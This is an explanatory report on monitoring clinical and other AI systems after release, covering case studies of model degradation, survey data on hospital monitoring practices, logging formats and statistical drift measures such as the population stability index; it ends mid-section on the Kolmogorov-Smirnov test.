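# Monitoring AI systems after release: how it works, why it lags behind testing, and what would prove it was done

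## What monitoring after release is, and why a passed test is not enough

Post-deployment monitoring is the repeated measurement of an artificial intelligence (AI) system and its immediate effects while people use it for real work, to find out when something has gone wrong. By 2008, software engineers were settling on shared methods for monitoring ordinary programs in use, according to *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). AI systems are harder to monitor, partly because the same input can produce a different output each time.

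Deployment is the period when a system is in real use, including partial use, so a hospital that switches on a model in one ward has deployed it. Pre-deployment testing is the evaluation done before a system, or a new version of it, goes into use. The developer is the organisation that builds the system, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it on people. Sometimes one organisation is both. Most of the concern is about high-risk applications, where errors can seriously harm someone's health, safety, rights or livelihood. Some laws define high-risk applications by listing them.

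A hypothetical hospital admits 2,000 patients a month, and 100 of them deteriorate, meaning that they become dangerously ill on the ward. A model reads every patient's record and alerts staff to 400 patients, including 80 of the 100 who deteriorate. The model's recall, the share of real events that it catches, is 80 out of 100, or 80%. Its precision, the share of its alerts that are right, is 80 out of 400, or 20%. (In medicine, these are called sensitivity and positive predictive value.) So each month staff answer 320 false alarms, and 20 patients deteriorate with no alert. Whether the model is worth using at these rates depends on what staff can do with an alert. Monitoring shows whether the rates are still the same a year later.

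### Monitoring, incident reports and audits

An incident is an event in which a deployed system causes harm or nearly does. Incident reporting starts when a person notices one. For example, a nurse finds a patient collapsed, sees that no alert came, and files a report. With monitoring, the hospital counts alerts and deteriorations every month, whether or not anyone has reported a problem.

The difference between monitoring and auditing is less settled. In *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) describe auditing as a way to assess an organisation's claims about its system's performance, safety and security. On that account, an auditor judges a system against a claim or a rule, often from outside, while the people who monitor it look for faults as they arise. But Vadlamani and colleagues also want audits to run continuously, which makes the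 two very similar, and participants in NIST's workshops left the difference as an open question.

Some developers propose that AI should report normal chest X-rays in the United Kingdom with no radiologist involved. Hospitals have traditionally checked X-ray reporting through discrepancy audits, which depend on radiologists' own reports. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* points out that this check would be lost without a radiologist, and that adverse-event reports are a poor substitute because staff file so few of them for medical devices. It suggests monitoring the AI by having radiologists read a random sample of the X-rays it had passed as normal.

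### Who can see what

No single organisation sees the whole of a deployed system. The developer has the deepest technical access, including the training data and the model's internals, but may know little about what happens after the sale. Rao and colleagues, quoting a 2024 index of transparency among AI companies, write that developers do not know how their models are being used unless a deployer monitors the use, or hears about it from a customer, and passes the information on. Contracts and privacy law can prevent deployers from sharing that information.

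Deployers see the patients, the staff and the outcomes, but often cannot look inside the model. Regulators may be able to ask for documents or logs. Vadlamani and colleagues place regulators' access somewhere between partial and full, though this is access in principle. *Safe beyond sale* (Stein and Dunlop, 2024) found that governments generally had no power to obtain routine information about who was using AI models, and that reports of AI incidents came only through voluntary schemes. Outside researchers and ordinary users see only inputs and outputs.

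In the hypothetical hospital, the vendor knows it changed the software on Tuesday, but only the hospital knows which patients got worse on Wednesday. The regulator learns of either event only when someone reports it.

### Two test results that did not hold up

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large American vendor of hospital record software, released a model that scored patients' risk of sepsis. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

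Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, checked a sepsis prediction model against 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults at the University of Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. The model had produced a score every 15 minutes. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, about 7%. At a score of 6 or higher, the model gave an alert in 6,971 stays (18%) but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, a recall of 33% and a precision of 12%. It picked out only 183 patients with sepsis whom clinicians had not given timely antibiotics, the patients for whom an alert is most useful.

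The study's summary measure was the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with the condition a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team measured 0.63.

Much of the gap came from what each side counted as a correct prediction. Karandeep Singh, who co-wrote the study, said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had developed the model on cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, and had dated onset from when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the one federal health agencies use, and excluded scores that came after clinicians had already acted. Epic disputed the findings, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests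 Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two sides differed over definitions. The case is strong evidence that a hospital can rely on a test figure that describes a different task from its own, but weak evidence that models decay, since nobody showed this one getting worse.

Later checks of the same model at other sites gave AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. In 2022 Epic released a second version, which hospitals can tune to their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed it through 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems and found AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92, better than the first version at every site. Precision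 stayed low. With the alert threshold set for 60% recall, between 13% and 26% of alerts were right. The threshold needed for this recall was 14 at one site and 37 at another, so a hospital that borrowed a neighbour's threshold could have missed many more cases or raised many more false alarms. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, more than 100 organisations were still running the original model.

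*From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI* concludes that accuracy in medical imaging depends on both the algorithm and the institution using it. The sepsis results fit that view well.

A hospital can find this out before anyone relies on the model by running a silent trial, in which the model runs on current patients but the clinicians treating them do not see its output. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) reports one in Toronto of a model for infants whose kidneys were swollen by poor drainage. The model used ultrasound images to estimate which kidneys had an obstruction that would need surgery. The team had 1,643 kidneys from 294 patients for development, and the model's AUC was 0.90 on a random fifth of those kidneys.

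The team then ran the model on live patients between August and December 2020. Across 523 kidneys, its AUC was 0.50, no better than chance. The model flagged every kidney as obstructed, so its recall was perfect but its predictions gave no useful information.

The main cause of the model's poor performance was the file format. The original images had been JPEG files, and the new ones were PNG files. When the team saved the new images as JPEGs and ran the model again, the AUC rose to 0.85. The team had first suspected differences between the two groups of patients. The new infants were younger (35 weeks on average, against 61), and more of the obstructed kidneys were on the right, but adding age and side to the model raised the AUC only to 0.51. After retraining on both sets of patients, the model reached an AUC of 0.91 to 0.92 on a third set of 711 kidneys, though it still raised a false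 alarm on nearly half of the kidneys that had no obstruction.

In *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026) reviewed 18 studies of medical AI after development and described silent trials as a step between testing and monitoring. They found that strong early results often did not hold up in new hospitals or with later patients. Monitoring is still needed after a silent trial ends, because the hospital keeps changing.

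### Four ways a test result expires

A model learns from inputs, written *x* (a patient's age, blood pressure or scan), and correct answers, written *y* (whether the patient deteriorated). The probability of any combination of the two splits into two parts:

*P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x)*

*P(x)* describes how likely each input is, and *P(y | x)* describes how likely each answer is for a given input. Either can change without the other. *Evaluating and Combating the Impact of Concept Drift* (2026), a study of systems that detect fraudulent messages, uses this distinction to classify drift. A system can also fail when neither has changed, because someone has altered the software around it or begun using it in a new way.

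A change in *P(x)*, the people or the data, is the easiest to picture. Suppose the invented hospital starts admitting healthier patients, so that 50 of the 2,000 deteriorate each month instead of 100. The model still catches 80% of them and still raises a false alarm on the same share of everyone else. It now catches 40 patients and raises about 328 false alarms, so precision drops from 20% to 11% even though the model hasn't changed.

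A real change of this sort affected Google's system for reading mammograms. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) set the system's threshold using data from 2016, then ran it silently in 2023 at 12 screening sites in London. At the two services that ran those sites, the system would have called back 11.3% and 12.3% of women for further examination, while the first human reader called back 3.8% and 5.3%. After about two weeks the team raised the threshold, and the system's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. The system ranked the images as well as before (the AUC was 0.98 in both periods), so the fault lay in the threshold. The researchers do not identify a single cause, but in the older data a newer type of scanner had already produced more call-backs than the one it replaced (10.9% against 6.3%).

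A change in *P(y | x)* is harder to spot, because the patients can look the same as before. If treatments improve, for example, a blood pressure that once meant a one-in-three risk of death might now mean one in five. *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality* examined intensive-care records from Silesia for 2010 to 2020. After adjustment for other factors, 15 of 37 links between patient factors and death differed significantly between earlier and later years. A model built on the earlier patients still ranked the later ones well by risk, because the changes partly offset one another, but by the final fifth of the data it was predicting too many deaths. The test used old records rather than a live system, and re-estimating only the baseline risk would have fixed the model.

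The model in that study had lost calibration, which is the match between predicted and actual risk. If a model gives a group of patients a 20% risk, about 20% of them should have the event. AUC measures only ranking, so it can stay high while the predicted risks become less accurate. *Validation is not enough* tracked several clinical systems after deployment and found that calibration consistently worsened before ranking did. The deterioration was associated more with missing and late data than with changes in the patients, which is a reason to be cautious about attributing every decline to such changes.

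The third way is an update to the system or to something connected to it. The Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, runs 17 imaging algorithms of its own, which together process more than 10,000 scans or series of images a week. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how the weekly count for two of them fell to zero. The first, which maps nerve fibres in the brain, stopped receiving images because somebody had changed the description attached to a type of scan, and the software that directs images to algorithms no longer recognised it. The second, which outlines the prostate for radiation treatment, was cut off from its images by a change in the technical architecture. Neither algorithm had become less accurate, so no accuracy test would have caught these failures. The team repaired the routing for the first and retired the second, since a replacement was already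 available. Kwong's PNG files are another example of this kind of problem.

Finally, people may use a system differently from the way its testers assumed. At Mayo, the number of times radiologists accepted, corrected or rejected one algorithm's results jumped in a single week. A new user who wanted results from an algorithm that measures kidney stones had been acting on results from one that measures body composition, because of how the viewing screen listed them. Accepting a result allows it to enter the patient's record. Cook and colleagues explained the mistake to the user and revised their training material. They report no harm from this small case. Both algorithms were working correctly throughout, so checking the accuracy of either one would not have revealed the mistake.

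### What there is to monitor

These failures showed up in measurements as different as a call-back rate, a calibration check, a weekly count of runs, and a log of user actions. Rao and colleagues sort such measurements into six categories. The table illustrates the categories with examples from the invented hospital.

| Category | What it covers | Example at the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | The share of deteriorating patients it catches each month |
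| Operational | Whether the service runs steadily | The hours in which laboratory results fail to reach the model |
| Human factors | How people and the system interact | How often nurses dismiss an alert without opening the record |
| Security | Attacks and misuse | Attempts to alter patient data on their way to the model |
| Compliance | Laws, standards and internal rules | Whether the hospital keeps the logs its rules require |
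| Large-scale impacts | Wide effects downstream | Whether alerts across a region pull intensive-care beds away from other patients |

To build the list, staff at NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation drafted a set of categories from 23 papers and compared it with sets that three language models had produced from the papers' abstracts. In April and May 2025 they held three workshops: one for 33 federal specialists, one for 26 outside experts, and one for 157 people from companies, universities and testing organisations. Participants at the largest workshop proposed their own categories before seeing the draft. The reading list meanwhile grew to 87 papers, and two reviewers sorted the workshop statements into the revised categories.

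The result records what informed people think and worry about, including the obstacles they face, but it does not measure how often anyone monitors AI systems. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that the categories overlap. Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop discussion than of the papers, while security received more attention in the papers. Operational and compliance monitoring received less attention in both, although a weekly count of runs, which is an operational measure, exposed both of the silent failures at Mayo.

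## How much less monitoring is done than testing

The best national figures on this gap come from American hospitals. Each year the American Hospital Association (AHA), their trade body, sends every US hospital a questionnaire on information technology, which the chief information officer usually fills in. The 2024 questionnaire was the first to include an item about monitoring AI. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) reports that 70.7% of hospitals evaluated their models for accuracy, 56.9% evaluated them for bias, and 58.1% evaluated or monitored them after implementation. By these figures, monitoring was about 13 percentage points less common than accuracy checks and about as common as bias checks.

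### The question behind the hospital figures

All three percentages come from one question about predictive models, such as those that estimate a patient's risk of sepsis. Hospitals reported what share of their models they had evaluated on their own data for accuracy, for bias, and through "post-implementation evaluation or monitoring". They could answer "all", "most", "some", "few", "none" or "don't know".

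*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) gives a fuller breakdown for the 1,587 responding hospitals that used predictive AI. Its authors work at the federal office that funds the survey. The last row below is 100% minus the paper's other figures.

| Answer | Accuracy | Bias | After implementation |
|---|---|---|---|
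| All or most models | 71% | 57% | 58% |
| Some or few models | 11% | 17% | 20% |
| Don't know | 15% | 21% | 18% |
| None | about 3% | about 5% | about 3% |

So all three headline figures refer to "all or most models", although Huang and colleagues leave that phrase out for monitoring. The 58.1% figure is the share of hospitals that monitor all or most of their models, and the other 42% includes hospitals that monitor only a few. About 79% reported monitoring at least a few of their models, and 82% had checked at least a few for accuracy, a gap of three points.

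Eighteen percent of respondents could not estimate how many models anyone was monitoring, even though their hospitals had chosen them for their knowledge of the subject. Yet only 3% of hospitals named no one accountable for evaluating their models, and 66% had a committee or task force for this.

Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025), in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, analysed the same survey but also included hospitals whose predictive models run only outside the electronic health record, for a total of 1,752. In this wider group, 65.6% of hospitals checked most or all of their models for accuracy, 52.9% checked them for bias and 53.3% monitored them. These shares are four or five points lower than in the narrower group, but the gap between accuracy and monitoring is almost the same, at 12.3 points.

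The paper's figures also set limits on how many hospitals check a model's accuracy but neglect to monitor it. It found that 46.7% of hospitals did all three things for most or all of their models. Since 65.6% checked accuracy, at most 18.9% did so without monitoring to the same extent. The lowest possible figure is 12.3%, if every hospital that monitored had also checked accuracy. By comparison, 32.6% did none of the three for most of their models, so hospitals that do little checking of any kind are considerably more common than hospitals that test but don't monitor.

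### Where the gap is wide and where it is narrow

Chang and colleagues break the answers down by type of hospital. The percentages below are again for all or most models.

| Hospitals | Accuracy | After implementation | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using the market-leading records vendor | 80% | 63% | 17 |
| Using other vendors | 52% | 49% | 3 |
| In a multi-hospital system | 76% | 62% | 14 |
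| Independent | 41% | 38% | 3 |
| Non-profit | 72% | 56% | 16 |
| Government-owned | 53% | 48% | 5 |
| For-profit | 83% | 81% | 2 |

A narrow gap between testing and monitoring can mean that hospitals do little of either, as is the case at independent hospitals. A patient is probably better off in a system hospital with a gap of 14 points. For-profit hospitals look best, but their figures for accuracy (83%), bias (83%) and monitoring (81%) are suspiciously similar, possibly because a few large chains gave the same answers for all their hospitals.

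The gap between testing and monitoring is widest among customers of the leading vendor, where testing has also grown quickly. The share of these customers that checked most or all of their models for accuracy rose from 69% in 2023 to 80% in 2024. Across all hospitals using predictive AI, that share rose from 63% to 71%, and the equivalent share for bias rose from 44% to 57%. The survey data can't show whether monitoring grew as fast, because the 2023 questionnaire did not cover it.

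### What the hospital figures leave out

The questionnaire's accuracy item does not specify when the check took place. A hospital could count a check it first made two years after it began using a model, so 71% is not strictly a figure for pre-deployment testing. If many of those checks came after launch, hospitals test less beforehand than the figure suggests, and the gap between testing and monitoring is smaller.

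Other features of the question probably make the gap look smaller than it is. The monitoring line covers "evaluation or monitoring", so a hospital that checked a model once, in the month after launch, is counted. The share of hospitals that measure repeatedly could be much lower than 58%. The question also covers only evaluations on the hospital's own data, which leaves out any testing a vendor did before selling the model. Of the hospitals that used predictive AI, 80% had models from their records vendor. Including vendors' work would raise the total for testing more than for monitoring, unless vendors also follow their models closely after the sale.

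The survey counts each hospital once, whether it has three models or fifty, and does not separate a model that schedules appointments from one that looks for sepsis. A hospital that answers "most models" could be leaving out its riskiest one.

The hospitals reported their own practices, and 51% of those surveyed responded. Huang and colleagues found that the hospitals that did not respond tended to be smaller and more rural, and less often belonged to a health system. All three analyses give extra weight to the kinds of hospital that responded less often. This corrects for size and location, but hospitals proud of their AI programmes may also have been more likely to respond, which the weighting does not correct for.

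### Generative AI has spread faster than the figures on monitoring it

The 2024 questions on evaluation covered only predictive models. Since then, hospitals have adopted generative AI, which produces text such as clinical notes and replies to patients. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that 77% of hospitals used it in 2025, based on a survey of 2,203. The most common use, at 73%, was software that listens to a consultation and drafts the note.

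The figure for 2024 was 32%, but it counts only tools built into the electronic health record, while the 2025 figure also includes tools outside it. The closest match for 2025 is 61%. Even this comparison is shaky, because in the same surveys the share of hospitals with predictive AI built into the record appears to have fallen from 71% to 57% within a year, which is hard to believe. The 2025 questionnaire separated tools inside the record from tools outside it, and some hospitals may have reclassified what they already had. Still, use of generative AI grew very fast on any reading of the figures.

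Richwine and colleagues report who uses generative AI tools, where the tools come from and what they do, but give no results on whether anyone evaluates or monitors them. The questionnaires have begun to cover the subject. In its *2025 AHA Annual Survey Information Technology Supplement* (2025), the American Hospital Association asked separately about generative AI when it asked how many tools a hospital had documentation for, including test results. In its 2026 form (2026), the question on evaluating predictive models has a note that the next question concerns generative AI. But the published 2024 and 2025 studies give no national rate of monitoring for generative AI, the kind of AI that hospitals are adopting fastest.

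In 2024 data, Everson and colleagues found that hospitals monitoring most or all of their predictive models were about as likely to already have generative AI in the health record as other hospitals that used predictive models (40.4% against 39.4%). The hospitals that monitored most or all of their models were much more likely to be planning to adopt it within a year (39.4% against 17.5%).

Among hospitals that had adopted generative AI or planned to within a year, those that did all three kinds of check on most of their predictive models were 12 percentage points less likely to have adopted it already than those that did only one, after adjusting for other differences. Careful hospitals may be waiting for more evidence. But hospitals that did none of the checks were also slower to adopt than those that did one, so the result does not mean that careless hospitals rush in.

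### The 9% figure from regulatory filings

*A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan and colleagues, 2024) examined public US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) documents for 692 devices. It found that 9% of the documents contained a prospective study for post-market surveillance, meaning a study that would follow the device's results once it was on sale. In discussions of medical AI, this finding is often cited as showing that only 9% of FDA-registered AI tools include a plan for surveillance after deployment. That claim is broader than the finding, because a developer could have had a surveillance plan without such a study, such as reviewing complaints or rechecking accuracy every year from routine records.

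Monitoring may also have happened without being mentioned in these documents, which leave out far more basic facts. El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review of 25 earlier reviews, that only 37% of the same documents gave a sample size and 81.6% did not report the age of the people studied. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covered devices cleared between September 1995 and July 2023. For most of them, neither the public summary nor any journal article gave the design and timing of a study. Every study has a sample size, a design and a date, so documents that omit these could easily omit a surveillance plan too.

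A company files for clearance before it sells the device, so the summary can describe what the company plans to do but not what it later did. The *Benefit-Risk Reporting* study also found reports of harm after sale for 5.2% of devices and recalls for 5.8%, none of which could have appeared in a clearance summary. If a hospital's radiology department rereads a sample of scans every month, the summary won't show that either, because the vendor filed it years earlier.

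The 9% figure could also overstate monitoring, because a company may promise a study and never finish it. The figure is good evidence that the public learns very little about surveillance plans from these filings, but it is nearly useless as an estimate of how many devices anyone monitors.

### What researchers publish

The academic literature shows a similar imbalance. In their July 2026 review of medical AI after development, El Arab and colleagues screened 628 records and kept 18, or about 3%. That figure doesn't measure the share of research that concerns monitoring, because the search terms included words as broad as "workflow" and "adoption", and many of the 475 records discarded on title and abstract alone had nothing to do with the question. Of the 153 articles they read in full, the reviewers rejected 34 for covering only model development or internal validation, and 36 for containing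 no original research.

The 18 studies fall into five categories, only one of which is live monitoring. The others are silent trials, tests of statistical methods for detecting change, examinations of weaknesses before deployment, and studies of how hospitals organise oversight. El Arab and colleagues describe the direct evidence from live use as limited, weighted towards radiology and concentrated in rich countries. They found no trial that tested whether monitoring improves care.

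An earlier review by Andersen and colleagues (2024), as summarised in *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, collected 39 sources on monitoring the performance of clinical AI. Only nine described a method that had been tested or used in a clinic, and most of the others were opinion papers, simulations or narrative accounts. Three sources covered monitoring for fairness between groups of patients, and one of those reported a method in clinical use.

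Published advice also gives less attention to what happens after release. Khan and colleagues (2024), in a review summarised in the same paper, looked at frameworks for bringing AI into clinical settings. They found that 84% covered planning and 60% covered evaluation, but only 24% covered improvement after deployment. This is one of the few measures that compares the stages before and after release on the same basis. However, it covers only recommendations, and a hospital may do more or less than its framework advises.

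These reviews are not independent confirmations. El Arab and colleagues warn that the 25 reviews in their collection may share some sources, so a complaint that recurs in many of them may rest on a few influential papers. Their July review also searched only for peer-reviewed articles in English, and did not systematically search preprints, vendors' documents or hospitals' internal reports. Routine monitoring would most likely appear there, since few journals want to publish routine checks that found no change.

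Even so, if 79% of the hospitals using predictive AI monitor at least a few models, as the hospital survey found, then well over a thousand American hospitals do so, while Andersen and colleagues found only nine descriptions of a monitoring method in clinical use or testing. The gap probably exists partly because hospitals don't publish most of their monitoring and partly because many of them count minimal checks as monitoring. Neither source shows how much of the gap each reason explains.

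When a study reports no monitoring after launch, some may still have taken place. A team that writes up how it built and introduced a model may submit the paper before there is any later oversight to report. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, November 2026), a short post by a physician who writes about medical AI, describes a review of 12 studies, none of which reported a formal mechanism for clinicians to oversee the system after launch. The post does not name the review, and its conclusion that monitoring after launch was "entirely absent" does not follow from the lack of reports.

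### AI companies

Outside medicine, most of the available measures cover what AI companies publish. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 and selected 1,178 on safety and reliability from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. The companies' research increasingly focused on aligning models and testing them before release, and gave less attention over time to problems that arise in use, such as bias.

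This measures research output, and a company can monitor its products closely without publishing a paper about it. Commercial secrecy and users' privacy both discourage publishing monitoring results. The result also depends on how the researchers sorted topics. They treat bias as a deployment problem, but a developer can study it before release, as many of the hospitals in the AHA survey presumably did.

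*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores large AI developers out of 100 on how much they disclose. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, but the fall is hard to interpret because the 2025 edition added new indicators, including some on monitoring, and scored several companies for the first time. Companies were most secretive about their training data, the computing power they used for training, and how people used their main models after release and with what effects. The secrecy therefore covered how models were made as well as what happened after release.

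Still, the finding on use and effects matters to outsiders. They have to rely largely on a chatbot developer's word about whether it monitors its product, just as readers of the hospital survey rely on the hospitals' word.

### How large a gap the figures support

The size of the gap depends heavily on what one counts. The share of hospitals that say they monitor most or all of their models is 12 or 13 points lower than the share that say they check them for accuracy. When the standard is at least a few models, the difference is three points. Monitoring does not lag behind bias checks. These modest differences count against the view that hospitals test thoroughly and then neglect monitoring. The gaps are wide in published advice and research, but those reflect the topics people write about and are a poor guide to practice.

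The hospital figures could still overstate monitoring, because they count a single check after launch the same as years of repeated measurement. A better survey would choose one high-risk model at each hospital and ask when it went live, when it was last checked before that, and when it has been checked since. Until someone collects those dates, the evidence shows only that American hospitals report somewhat less monitoring than testing of their predictive models, that about a third of them do little of either, and that outsiders can inspect very little of the monitoring that hospitals and AI companies may be doing.

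## Logging what a system does and detecting changes in its inputs

A hospital that monitors a model needs a record of what the model did. For each run, a useful log includes the input, the output, the software version, the time, what staff did with the output, and what later happened to the patient. If any of these is missing, the hospital won't be able to answer some questions about the model.

| Missing from the log | Question the hospital cannot answer |
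|---|---|
| Input | When the model missed a patient, had it received that day's laboratory results? |
| Output | Did the model raise an alert for the patient who collapsed on Wednesday? |
| Software version | Did false alarms rise because of Tuesday's update? |
| Time | Did the alert come before the doctors had already noticed? |
| Staff response | Did nurses dismiss the alert, or act on it and prevent a collapse? |
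| Outcome | Was the alert right? |

Staff responses also affect how the hospital should interpret patient outcomes. If a nurse acts on an alert and the patient recovers, a log that omits the nurse's action makes a useful alert look like a false alarm.

Medicine has no standard format for these records. Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025) propose one, MedLog, in *A global log for medical AI*, based on the shared format that computer systems use to record events. Its nine fields cover the items in the table as well as who or what requested the run, which patient it concerned, the model's intermediate steps and users' comments. The software opens a record when a run begins, so even a run that crashes is logged, and it can add the outcome weeks later. A run that never starts leaves no record, which is why the Mayo Clinic needed the weekly counts to find its two silent algorithms.

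The University Hospital of Bern tried MedLog on a model that warns of circulatory and respiratory failure in intensive care. Over 114 days, MedLog collected 223,840 records on 212 patients. Clinicians had noticed frequent alarms just after admission, and 16.5% of all logged alarms came in that first hour. The rate was about the same for patients who later deteriorated as for those who stayed stable, so the hospital stopped sending that hour's alarms to doctors.

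The Bern log also showed that the model's estimate of risk fell as a patient's latest laboratory results aged from under 2 hours to over 22, even in patients who deteriorated within the next eight hours. Staff at the bedside could not see this fault because, although they can complain about too many alarms, they have no way to notice a missing one.

### Why a missing record is hard to rebuild

If a hospital kept no log, rerunning the old software on its stored patient records may not reproduce the model's original output, because those records change after the model has read them. For example, a nurse might measure a patient's blood pressure at 2 pm and enter it at 5 pm, marked with the time of measurement. A later search would find a 2 pm reading that the model didn't have when it ran at 3 pm.

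In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Ötles, Oh and colleagues (2021) measured how much such differences matter for a model that predicted which patients at the University of Michigan's hospitals would catch *Clostridioides difficile*, a bowel infection. The team had built the model from a research database that received data a day to a week late, after extra processing. To run it live, they had to build a faster feed with delays under eight hours.

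On 26,864 live hospital stays, the model's AUC was 0.767, compared with 0.778 on the previous year's stored data, a difference small enough to be chance. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0), worsened more clearly, from 0.163 to 0.189. Ötles and colleagues attribute most of the decline to the data feed and little of it to changes in patients or care. Rerunning the model on stored data would therefore have produced different scores from the ones it gave at the time.

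Other parts of the record can disappear altogether. The vendor may have replaced the old version of the software, and a generative system can give a different answer to the same input. Hospital record systems keep audit logs of what staff opened and when, but Noori and colleagues point out that these logs do not record the use of AI models.

### Split logs and private data

The vendor and the hospital each hold only part of the record, so joining the parts requires a shared identifier for each run. Participants in workshops that Rao and colleagues held at NIST raised this problem of logs scattered across separate machines and suppliers. They also said they could not see what outside applications did with their data, or which AI tools employees used on personal devices.

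Whoever keeps the log decides which events to record and how to define them. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) warn in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that two systems can appear to perform differently partly because their operators record different things. The operator usually has the fullest record and an interest in what it shows, and can edit the log later unless something prevents it.

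More complete logs put patients' privacy at greater risk, since even a log without names can identify a patient through its times and details. MedLog allows a hospital to keep a short record of every run and a detailed one only for a random sample or for risky cases, and to delete records after a set period. This saves storage and protects patients. A hospital that keeps full inputs for one run in ten can still estimate how often laboratory results are missing, but when a particular patient collapses, it will usually be unable to check what data the model received.

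### Comparing recent inputs with a reference

Operators can see a system's inputs immediately, but often don't learn the outcomes until much later. Banks have long faced this problem. A lender that counts a customer as defaulting after three missed payments in 12 months must wait a year to learn whether its predictions were right. In the meantime, it can check whether this month's applicants resemble those whose data it used to build the model.

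Drift is a change over time in a system's inputs, or in how those inputs relate to the correct answer. To look for drift in the inputs, a monitoring team computes a distance between a recent window of data and data from a chosen reference period, and raises an alarm if the distance passes a threshold.

The choice of reference data affects which changes the team can find. Comparing current inputs with the training data shows whether today's patients still resemble the ones the model learned from. Comparing them with last month's inputs works well for catching a sudden fault, but can miss a slow change because each month looks much like the one before. A shorter comparison window lets the team detect a change sooner, but it contains fewer cases, so the results vary more by chance.

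In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) divide drift into the types below. Here *x* stands for the inputs and *y* for the correct answer, or label.

| Type | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | *P(x)*, the mix of inputs | *P(y \| x)*, the risk for a given input | The hospital admits older patients, but age carries the same risk as before |
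| Label shift | *P(y)*, how common the event is | *P(x \| y)*, how patients with or without the event look | Flu becomes more common in winter, but each case looks like ordinary flu |
| Concept drift | *P(y \| x)*, the risk for a given input | *P(x)*, the mix of inputs | A new treatment lowers the risk for patients with the same readings |

Real changes often combine these types. Label shift usually shows up in the inputs, because the overall mix of patients is made up of those who have the event and those who don't:

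*P(x) = P(x | event) × P(event) + P(x | no event) × P(no event)*

If events become more common, so do readings typical of sick patients. *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* gives an example of concept drift: a model trained on COVID-19 patients before vaccination would greatly overestimate the risk of death once most people were vaccinated.

### The population stability index

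The measure that banks use most is the population stability index (PSI). The team sorts cases into bands and compares the share in each:

*PSI = Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ) × ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)*

Here *qᵢ* is the share of cases in band *i* in the reference period, *pᵢ* is the share in the recent window, and Σ means adding up the results for all bands. Suppose the invented hospital's patients become older:

| Age band | Reference share | Recent share | Contribution to PSI | Model's recall |
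|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 60 | 50% | 40% | 0.022 | 88% |
| 60 to 79 | 30% | 30% | 0 | 80% |
| 80 and over | 20% | 30% | 0.041 | 60% |

The index is about 0.063, so the hospital would get no warning under the usual rule. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) describes this rule, under which a value below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 means a small change, and anything higher means a substantial change.

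Its model nevertheless catches fewer patients. If patients in every band are equally likely to deteriorate, overall recall is the average of the three recalls, weighted by each band's share of patients. It has fallen from 80% to 77.2% (0.4 × 88 + 0.3 × 80 + 0.3 × 60). With 100 deteriorations a month, the model misses about three more patients. If it had worked equally well at every age, the same shift would not have changed its recall. The index measures only how far the population has shifted, not how well the model works in each age band.

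The thresholds of 0.1 and 0.25 are also hard to justify, because the index depends on the number of cases and bands. With ten bands and no real change, the index averages roughly 9 divided by the number of recent cases, which is 0.18 for 50 cases and 0.0045 for 2,000. If a band is empty in one period and occupied in the other, the index becomes infinite.

A high value also doesn't show what caused the change. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a credit model that treats more than two recent credit enquiries as a sign of risk. When a new lender checks the whole population for marketing, everyone gains an enquiry and the population appears riskier, although nobody's finances have changed.

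### Two statistical tests

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares two distributions without needing bands. Its distance is the largest gap between their running totals:

*D = max |F_q(x) − F_p(x)|*

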